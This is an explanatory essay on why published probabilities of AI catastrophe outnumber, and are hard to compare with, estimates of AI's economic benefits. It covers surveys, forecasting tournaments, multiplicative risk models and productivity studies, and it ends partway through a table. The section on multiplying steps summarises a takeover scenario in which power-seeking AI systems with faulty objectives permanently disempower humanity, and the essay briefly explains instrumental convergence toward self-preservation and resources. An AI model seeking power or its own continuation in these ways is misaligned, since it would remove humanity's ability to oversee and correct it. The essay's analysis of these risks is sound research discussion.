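# Why AI Catastrophe Is Estimated More Often Than AI's Benefits, and Whether It Matters

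## What a fair comparison of AI risk and benefit estimates requires

Some forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give the chance that it ends in disaster, while others describe or measure the good it could do. The two kinds usually take quite different forms. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports a December 2024 survey of authors from leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which AI has beaten most diseases but gives no expected value for it, so a newcomer who reads both has to compare a probability with a description.

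A *catastrophe estimate* is a published probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe, lasting loss. Researchers informally call this probability "p(doom)" and disagree widely about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. A *benefit estimate* is a published figure for what AI adds to income, health, knowledge or welfare, compared with a stated alternative. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes growth, science or medicine at least as much as the industrial revolution changed production. A chatbot that saves an office worker an hour a week produces a benefit, but that alone does not make it transformative.

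A catastrophe estimate gives a probability without the size of the loss, while a benefit estimate gives a quantity, such as dollars a year or deaths avoided, often without its likelihood. Calculating an expected value requires both, because it is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. So "10%" and "$1 trillion" cannot be compared until someone estimates the size of the loss and the likelihood of the benefit. Those missing figures are also needed to find the *break-even risk*, the probability of catastrophe at which a choice's expected gains and losses are equal. Surveys that ask about good outcomes also leave out their size. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but those answers are also percentages and do not measure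 how large the benefits would be.

### Five tests of rigor

*Rigor* here means the degree to which an estimate has a defined outcome, a stated baseline, visible steps and reported uncertainty, and can be checked by others. A rigorous estimate can still turn out to be less accurate than a guess.

In a hypothetical example, a computer scientist, Dr. Lind, tells a newspaper that there is a 15% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100, and a consultancy publishes a report estimating that AI will add $4 trillion a year to world income by 2040. The report includes the spreadsheet used for this estimate, which multiplies the share of work AI can do, the saving on each task and the share of firms that adopt AI.

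Lind defines the outcome clearly, because everyone can agree what it would mean for no human to be alive in 2100. Real estimates are often vaguer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that civilization could collapse without humans going extinct, because people live in scattered places and some would adapt, so an argument for extinction has to include something else that kills the survivors. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who expects humanity to survive without power can still give a high probability.

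Definitions of "catastrophe" vary even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated risks over several rounds, defines it as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe must kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today means over 800 million. Damage of $100 billion counts there only as a "major harm event". Listing the two sets of percentages under one heading therefore compares different disasters.

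An estimate can also be misreported or misread as describing a different outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute later corrected the wording, because the question had asked what share of the panel would say that rapid progress best matched events. The consultancy's $4 trillion is a clear estimate of income, but readers would misread it if they took it as a measure of how much better life gets.

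Both invented estimates fail on the *counterfactual baseline*, meaning what would have happened without the AI system or policy whose effect is being measured. Lind does not say whether she assumes that governments and companies carry on as they are. That assumption can change an estimate substantially. AI Impacts' table of published figures, *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, lists three estimates from the researcher Adam Gleave for the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60–70% without intervention from people working on AI safety, 30–40% with a middling effort, and 10–20% in the best case.

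Estimates that circulated in September 2026 also can't sensibly be averaged, because they have different time limits and conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

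The Forecasting Research Institute does better by asking about two described worlds. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. But the two worlds may differ in ways other than the speed of progress, so neither is a clean baseline for the other, and a clean baseline may not exist. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that climate scientists can describe a world without mitigation fairly well, while AI companies make their systems controllable as part of making a product anyone would buy. Nobody can then describe a world with AI but no safety work. The consultancy's estimate has a smaller version of this problem, because the consultancy does not say whether AI adds $4 trillion to a world with no AI or to one with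 today's AI.

The consultancy meets the requirement to show its steps, since a reader who thinks firms will adopt AI more slowly can change one cell and see the total fall. Lind shows no steps, though catastrophe estimates can include them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk by 2070 into six conditional steps, from whether it becomes feasible to build the relevant systems to whether the result is an existential catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Nate Soares used the same steps and got 77%. Showing the steps does not bring agreement, but it lets readers find the step at which two people disagree.

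Narayanan and Kapoor write that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic by pointing to a record of similar events, reasoning from a trusted model, or asking for faith in personal judgment. Estimates of asteroid risk have the first two, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate roughly what a large one would do. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither, they argue, which leaves "feelings dressed up as numbers". The criticism is strong, but it also applies to estimates of AI's benefits, because there is no record of past transformative AIs to base them on.

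A probability is easily confused with a statement of how uncertain that probability is. Lind's 15% is how likely she thinks human extinction is, but it doesn't show whether she would find 5% or 40% just as reasonable. The distinction matters more when an estimate multiplies several uncertain steps. If two independent steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, their product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, but the risk is under 10% in three of the four cases. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates accounted for the uncertainty in each step of such a chain and reached a best estimate of about 1.6%, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%. He argues that averages are misleading here. They do hide the spread, but someone who must make a single choice with no chance to learn more still has reason to use the average. The consultancy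 only partly reports its uncertainty if it gives a low case of $2 trillion and a high case of $6 trillion without saying how likely each is.

The last requirement is that an estimate can be proved wrong, which is hard for Lind's to meet. If people are alive in 2100, that won't refute her 15%, because she gave that outcome 85%. If they aren't, nobody will be left to check. Current data help little. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny risk, but that figure would describe today's systems and not the future ones that worry people.

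Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's record on other questions cannot show that her estimates of very rare risks are reliable. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every very rare risk. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two standard rules for grading forecasts. These totals assume that only one question in a hundred concerns a very rare event. A test made entirely of rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but the problem remains for the records that forecasters actually have.

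The consultancy can never observe its total either, because nobody will see a 2040 without AI. But by 2030 statisticians can compare the adoption rate in its spreadsheet with the real one. Lind would pass four tests and part of the fifth if she wrote that her 15% assumes the laws and safety spending of 2026, listed the steps behind it, gave a range, and, like the consultancy, included a prediction that can be checked by 2030.

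### Three claims inside the word "asymmetry"

People who say that estimates of AI's risks and benefits are asymmetric may mean that there are more estimates of catastrophe, that those estimates use better methods, or that they more directly address the dispute over whether transformative AI ends in extinction or in very large gains.

More estimates do not necessarily mean better evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question about extinction or disempowerment and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among human experts. The paper warns that the answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. The 241 answers therefore add hardly any evidence about catastrophe. The AI Impacts table has a milder version of this problem,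 since its 25 rows come from 15 people.

An estimate made with a better method doesn't necessarily address a more relevant question. The study of 272 experts used anonymous ratings, feedback and revision, a more careful method than those behind most percentages in the news. But its threshold of one million deaths by 2030 is far short of extinction. On the benefit side, a randomized trial of an AI tool in a hospital could pass all five tests without measuring the value of transformative AI.

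An estimate can address the disputed outcome directly and still have no method behind it. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as reported in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The number of people who publish or repeat such an estimate changes neither how direct it is nor how well founded it is.

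### The argument that the imbalance causes bias

The claim that matters for public life is that the imbalance leads people and governments to give catastrophe too much weight relative to benefits. A reasonable benchmark for "too much" is the judgment the same people would reach if they had equally rigorous estimates of both. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict AI, and so leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. A reader of their essay objected that anyone who finds the forecasts unreliable can hardly be confident that restriction is unnecessary. The benchmark of equal rigor can be applied without settling that dispute first.

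The argument has four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The gap exists: for transformative AI, catastrophe estimates outnumber benefit estimates. A search that turned up a comparable stock of benefit estimates would refute this. So might a stricter count, if many catastrophe numbers turned out to be repeats of a few. The answer could also change with time, as the Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2026 that the next round of its expert panel would cover AI's benefits.

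2. The gap reflects who writes and what is easy to count, and not what matters. Evidence that researchers concentrate on catastrophe because it is the more useful thing to know would refute this, for example if extinction is irreversible while most benefits will arrive whether or not anyone forecasts them. It is not enough to show that the choice of respondents changes the answer, though it plainly does. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a median of about 50% to a question adapted from one on which AI researchers had given 5%. That concerns how high the numbers are, not why so few people publish the other kind. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who join the field already believe that AI can change the world. But the same belief should produce large benefit estimates as well, so something else has to explain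 why they are scarce.

3. Judges give more weight to the side that has numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor assert a "strong cognitive bias" of this kind, without citing an experiment. One in which readers gave a vivid account of cured diseases as much weight as a percentage would count heavily against the premise. So would signs that people take a number and draw the opposite lesson from it. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was *only* 15%.

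4. No other influence cancels the effect. Advertising, investors' hopes and daily use of helpful products could all push people toward the benefits, with no benefit estimate in sight. If such influences turned out to be as strong as the pull of catastrophe numbers, the other three premises could be true and overall judgment would still not lean toward catastrophe.

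## How estimates of AI catastrophe are made

Nearly every published estimate of AI catastrophe starts with someone's judgment of a probability. Asking people for probabilities or quantities under a set procedure is called *elicitation*. In a survey, the organizers ask hundreds or thousands of people a question once and report the median answer. In a forecasting tournament, they ask fewer people, have them read one another's reasons, and score their forecasts as the outcomes become known. A modeler splits the catastrophe into steps, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them. Those probabilities are still someone's judgment, though multiplying them looks more scientific than polling.

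### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted numbers come from a series of surveys that Katja Grace has led since 2016. For the largest, in October 2023, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025.

For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). The median respondent gave 10% to the extremely good outcome and 5% to the extremely bad one. The mean for extremely bad was 9% because a minority gave much larger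 numbers.

On the only question that treated extreme success and extreme failure alike, researchers thought success was twice as likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines in January 2024 were all about the 5% estimate for catastrophe.

The gap between the median probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes used to be wider. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they were 20% and 5%. By 2022 the first had fallen to 10% and the second was still 5%, so on this measure researchers had become less hopeful but not more afraid. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, and nearly half of those who expected more good than bad still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome.

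Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, specifically about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The largest group, 1,321 people, estimated the chance that future AI advances cause this outcome. A second group got the same question with a limit of 100 years. The remaining 661 estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI causes it. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the first question, 41% with the time limit and 51% for loss of control. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, respectively.

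The time limit lowered the answers, as it should. The loss-of-control wording doubled the median, even though losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity (a terrorist with an AI-designed virus is another) and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself, but a phrase that brought a particular scenario to mind was enough to raise the estimates.

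Wording changed the answers about timing even more. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference. Since the answers differ by 69 years between two descriptions of nearly the same event, the respondents probably don't hold a precise probability of extinction either, though they have to give one to answer the survey question.

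The same survey covers harms in far more detail than benefits. Respondents rated how much concern each of eleven harmful scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups making powerful tools and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations were both at 73%, and worsening inequality was at 71%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating could mean respondents thought a scenario was likely, terrible, or both.

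The survey's published results on AI's impacts include no matching list of hopes. They give no probability that AI cures a major disease or ends extreme poverty, and no estimate of what either would be worth. Two of the five options in the long-run question are good outcomes. The survey also covered 39 tasks that AI might learn, several of them valuable, like building a payment website or folding laundry, but respondents estimated when AI would learn them, not how much that would be worth. This is fairly direct evidence that catastrophe estimates outnumber benefit estimates, because the same organizers, surveying the same experts, asked less about benefits than about harms. It doesn't show whether those experts could have said anything useful about benefits.

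### Who answers

Portfolio reports that the median estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% in the next AI Impacts survey, in December 2024, and that the mean was 18.3%.

A small change of opinion, four or five respondents in a hundred, was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three extinction questions of 2023, weighted by the size of each group, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. In December 2024, again across three wordings, 51% did. People like round numbers, and few of them answer 7%, so the median jumps from 5% straight to 10% when the share answering at least 10% passes one half.

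The spread of the estimates is more informative than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything, which is a little strong, since about half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more. But a newspaper that prints "10%" with no range leaves out a 25-fold range among the middle half of respondents.

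AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a response rate of 15% from 18,459 working addresses, and in 2024 the rate was 10%. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey, which would raise its risk estimates. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they didn't know beforehand who was worried about AI, so they couldn't compare response rates by level of worry.

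The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the invitations came. Nobody knows how their answers would have changed the median. The data were also more than 18 months old when they were published. In December 2024, 34% of respondents were most optimistic about faster AI progress and 34% about slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the results may or may not reflect a change in opinion.

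Who is surveyed affects the estimates more than any of this. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. AI authors had given a median of 10% on a similar question.

The difference may partly reflect who becomes a safety leader, since people who think AI is harmless rarely choose careers in preventing AI catastrophe. It may also reflect what safety leaders know, since they have thought longest about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives the second explanation some support. Only 21% of its 111 AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation and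 resources. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Knowledge might cause worry, or worried people might go and read about AI safety. Neither a survey taken at one moment nor the 25% figure can separate these explanations.

Interviews are even more selective. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recently published conversations with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are overrepresented.

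Answers also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. This doesn't contradict the 10% estimate, since someone can think extinction has a one in ten chance and still worry more about deepfakes. But the combination is odd, and some respondents may not have meant the 10% very seriously.

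### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are meant to make people think harder about their estimates than surveys do. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with subject experts and *superforecasters*, people selected for their unusually accurate records on earlier questions, usually about politics or economics. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams within their own group, and then in mixed teams where experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

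The question was narrower than in the surveys, because it covered extinction by 2100 but not disempowerment. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, the median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. Months of argument hardly brought the sides closer, which suggests that people don't disagree about AI risk simply because they haven't heard the other side's arguments.

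These medians came with confidence intervals, from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. The intervals describe only how much each group's median might have changed if the organizers had drawn a different set of similar people, not the range in which the true risk lies.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, despite their better general record. This is weak evidence that their 0.38% estimate may be too low, since slower progress would leave less time for a disaster before 2100. The evidence is weak because forecasters can misjudge how fast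 AI learns mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which answers new questions every few months. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published on Insider.gr, calls the panel the best attempt its writers know of, but also says that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all. In spring 2026, the panel's median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with catastrophe defined as an event well short of extinction.

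Panelists also forecast nearer-term events. If AI progress is rapid, the experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute also publishes the forecasters' reasons, which can be more useful than the medians. For example, Anthropic, a leading AI company, had chosen to hold back its Mythos model. Forecasters who expected governments to restrict AI models soon took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected restrictions to come late thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. The two groups agreed about the event but disagreed about how governments would respond to it, which percentages alone would not show.

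| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI authors | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| AI authors | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | Spring 2026 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
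| Expert panel, rapid progress | Spring 2026 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Most pairs of rows differ in who made the estimate, the outcome and the date. The two tournament rows differ only in who made the estimate, yet the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'.

### Multiplying the steps

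Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is the standard example of a model. It covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems with faulty objectives gain power that humans never get back. The systems he considers outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them carry out those plans. Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

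| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
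| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5% total in the table depends heavily on the two 40% figures. If both were 80% and the other figures stayed the same, the total would be about 21%. Nobody has measured either figure, and someone could reasonably choose 40% or 80%. Both are judgments about technology that didn't exist when Carlsmith wrote. He later raised his total to more than 10%.

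Splitting an estimate into a long chain of steps makes it easier to follow, but can also bias the total downward. People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%, even when it is close to certain. If they cautiously give each of six steps 80%, the total is 26%, and splitting the same story into ten steps would lower it further. A chain also covers only the scenario it describes. Carlsmith's table doesn't include an engineered pandemic that a human plans with AI's help, so its 5% was not an estimate of all the risk from AI.

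Bates kept the structure but changed the inputs. He gathered many people's estimates for each step and treated their spread as a measure of how uncertain the step is. A computer then drew one value for each step, multiplied the values, and repeated this thousands of times, which produced a distribution of possible risks rather than a single number. Most of the results are small because the product can never be higher than its lowest factor. If one step is drawn at 2%, the total can't exceed 2%, whatever the other five are. This is why Bates's best estimate was about 1.6%, even though a simple average of the opinions would be much higher.

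How much the method lowers the result depends on whether the draws are independent. In the earlier example, two steps that are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90% give an average risk of 25% if they are independent. If the uncertainties instead have a common cause, such as whether AI systems are generally hard to control, both steps are high or both are low. The risk is then equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and the average rises to 41%. A reader who thinks that Carlsmith's steps all depend on a few underlying facts about AI has good reason to expect a larger share of high-risk worlds than independent draws produce.

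Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adds detail about the events that would come before extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the three-round study of 272 experts, splits AI risk into 24 kinds and states its baseline as business as usual. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds. They expected the most severe harms from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

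If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks aren't independent, since competition makes dangerous capabilities more likely and those capabilities make cyberattacks worse. The bar for a catastrophe also includes $100 billion in losses. Still, the experts may not have checked what their separate answers imply together. Their forecast can at least be tested in 2030.

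*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires an extinction scenario to include something that kills the scattered survivors of a collapse. Carlsmith's chain doesn't need that step because he counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. An estimate of extinction alone would need it, and adding it could only lower the probability.

### Can anything support such a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods yields a number fit for policy. They consider the possible sources of support for such a number in turn.

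A *reference class* is a set of similar past events whose frequency is used to estimate the probability of a new one. A car insurer, for example, can use the records of millions of drivers. For AI, one could pick past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and conclude that the risk is tiny. One could as easily pick species that met a much more capable rival, many of which died out, and conclude that the risk is high. There is no data for choosing between the two classes.

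A tested theory could substitute for a record of past cases. Carlsmith's chain is closer to a well-organized list of questions than to a tested theory, since no one has a way to determine whether the probability of the third step should be 40% or 80%.

The remaining reason to accept an estimate is trust in the forecaster, and the persuasion tournament tends to support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about that. Its participants had strong forecasting records or deep expertise, money at stake, and months to talk, but their estimates still differed widely at the end.

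They conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense over a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Many people who worry about AI could accept this. The dispute is over what it implies for stronger measures, such as a limit on training new models.

One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the same ignorance leaves 0.1% as unsupported as 10%, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were low. They can answer that they never claimed a low number. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can accept, and an unsupported probability isn't one. The dispute is then about who owes a justification, not about forecasting. Someone who thinks companies owe the public a justification before they build something that might kill everyone can start from the same ignorance and demand a halt.

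Low estimates are also weak grounds for inaction because, as a commenter on Hanania's article points out, some optimistic forecasters surely assume that governments will step in. If a forecaster says 2% because she expects strict laws, it would be absurd to cite her estimate as a reason not to pass them. Similarly, a forecaster who says 50% may be assuming that nobody will do anything. An estimate can help with decisions about regulation only if the forecaster says what she assumed.

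Another commenter thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. That seems right for measures that require little sacrifice. Of the researchers who answered in December 2024, 72% wanted more work on AI safety, and almost anyone could agree with them without settling on a probability. The view is less convincing for measures like stopping AI development, which would mean giving up whatever good AI could do. In that case it matters whether the risk is 0.38% or 25%.

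Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probabilities shouldn't be treated like the measured failure rate of an aircraft part. But they go too far if they mean that the numbers contain no information. The surveys are decent evidence of what researchers believe, and they rule out the claim that people in the field generally regard extinction as a fantasy.

None of the estimates passes all five tests of rigor. The AI Impacts surveys and the poll of safety leaders do worst because they combine extinction with disempowerment, leave future policy unstated, and collect a single number without reasons. The tournament and the expert panel define their outcomes better, publish reasons, and include questions that can show who was wrong, and the panel at least separates slow from rapid progress. Carlsmith's chain with Bates's distributions passes the tests for outcome, steps and uncertainty. It partly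 passes the test for checking, since people would notice $1 trillion in damage before humanity lost all power, but it has no clear baseline for what governments and companies do in the meantime. The study of 272 experts has a baseline and a deadline of 2030, but it isn't about extinction.

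## How estimates of AI's benefits are made

AI's benefits are easier to estimate than the risk of extinction because some of the benefits have already arrived and researchers can measure them. Economists use three main methods. They run experiments that compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't, calculate what the savings found in these experiments would add to the whole economy, and ask experts to forecast growth.

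### Experiments on workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that gave an AI assistant to some agents earlier than others. The agents still waiting for it provided the counterfactual baseline. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices.

Results vary a lot between tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review by aleximas of about twenty such studies, also lists some failures. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or barred for each task.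 They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and coding tools have improved since, but the misjudgment is a good reason to distrust any estimate of benefits that relies on users' own sense of how much time they saved.

An average can also hide harm to some people. When researchers gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser, they found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly did 8–10% worse.

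A good experiment of this kind can pass all five tests of rigor, but it covers only one tool and one kind of work over a short period. A programmer who spends 30% of the week writing code and starts writing it twice as fast saves at most 15% of the week, because meetings and code reviews take as long as before.

Savings on tasks may therefore not show up in wages or company results for some time. aleximas describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys to official records for 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Those workers might still have produced more for the same pay. But at a webinar hosted by Princeton (2026), the economist Nick Bloom presented a survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI and 91% reported no effect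 on their productivity over the past three years.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists mostly use *Hulten's theorem* to turn an estimate for one kind of work into a national figure. According to the theorem, a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. If trucking makes up 5% of an economy and becomes 10% cheaper, overall productivity rises by about 0.5%.

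The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. He estimated the ten-year gain in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

| Input | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up | 20% | 20% |
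| Share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labor cost on each task | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labor's share of the total cost | 57% | 0.7% |

In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, 0.7% is about $210 billion. The 27% is the average of the 14% gain among support agents and a 40% gain in a writing experiment, so the estimate applies the results of two experiments to all the work that AI might change. Both experiments involved tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and Acemoglu expects smaller savings on harder ones. In June 2026 he still put the gain for the whole decade at roughly 0.55%, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

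*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) used the same formula but doubled the first input to 40%, mainly because the two economists interpreted one score differently. Both relied on a study that scored tasks by how much of each AI could do, with 0.5 meaning between 50% and 90%. Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task, and left those tasks out. Arnon used the study's definition and counted them at 70%.

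Arnon kept the 23% figure, which comes from the same 2024 study that Acemoglu used. If that study is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction, so their agreement on the figure is not extra evidence for it. Arnon also assumed that savings on each task would rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. He found that AI would make US GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075, which he calls "material but not transformative".

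In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) replaced the 23% with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. They considered slow, medium and fast adoption, based on the histories of electricity, computers and mobile phones. Assuming a 30% gain on each affected task, they estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and Britain. For Italy and Japan, which have more manufacturing and less finance and software, the range was 0.2 to 0.8 points.

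Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations with Claude would have taken without AI, and found an average time saving of about 80%. If the whole US economy adopted such systems over ten years, Anthropic calculated, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and its 80% is well above what most experiments find, partly because it leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation. In the company's favor, it published a comparison of Claude's time estimates with real records for 1,000 programming tasks, which showed that Claude's estimates were slightly less accurate than the developers' own. It also says that the 1.8% isn't a forecast, because the calculation assumes that AI stops improving.

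The largest estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), is a gain of about 20% over ten years. The paper multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a 175.1% productivity boost and a 57% labor share. But Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. If 175% means that a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, the saving is 64%, and the formula gives about 7%. The paper also omits the 23% for tasks that are profitable to automate. Including it lowers the gain to about 1.7%, close to Arnon's figure.

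| Estimate | Assumption that sets it apart | Gain after about ten years |
|---|---|---|
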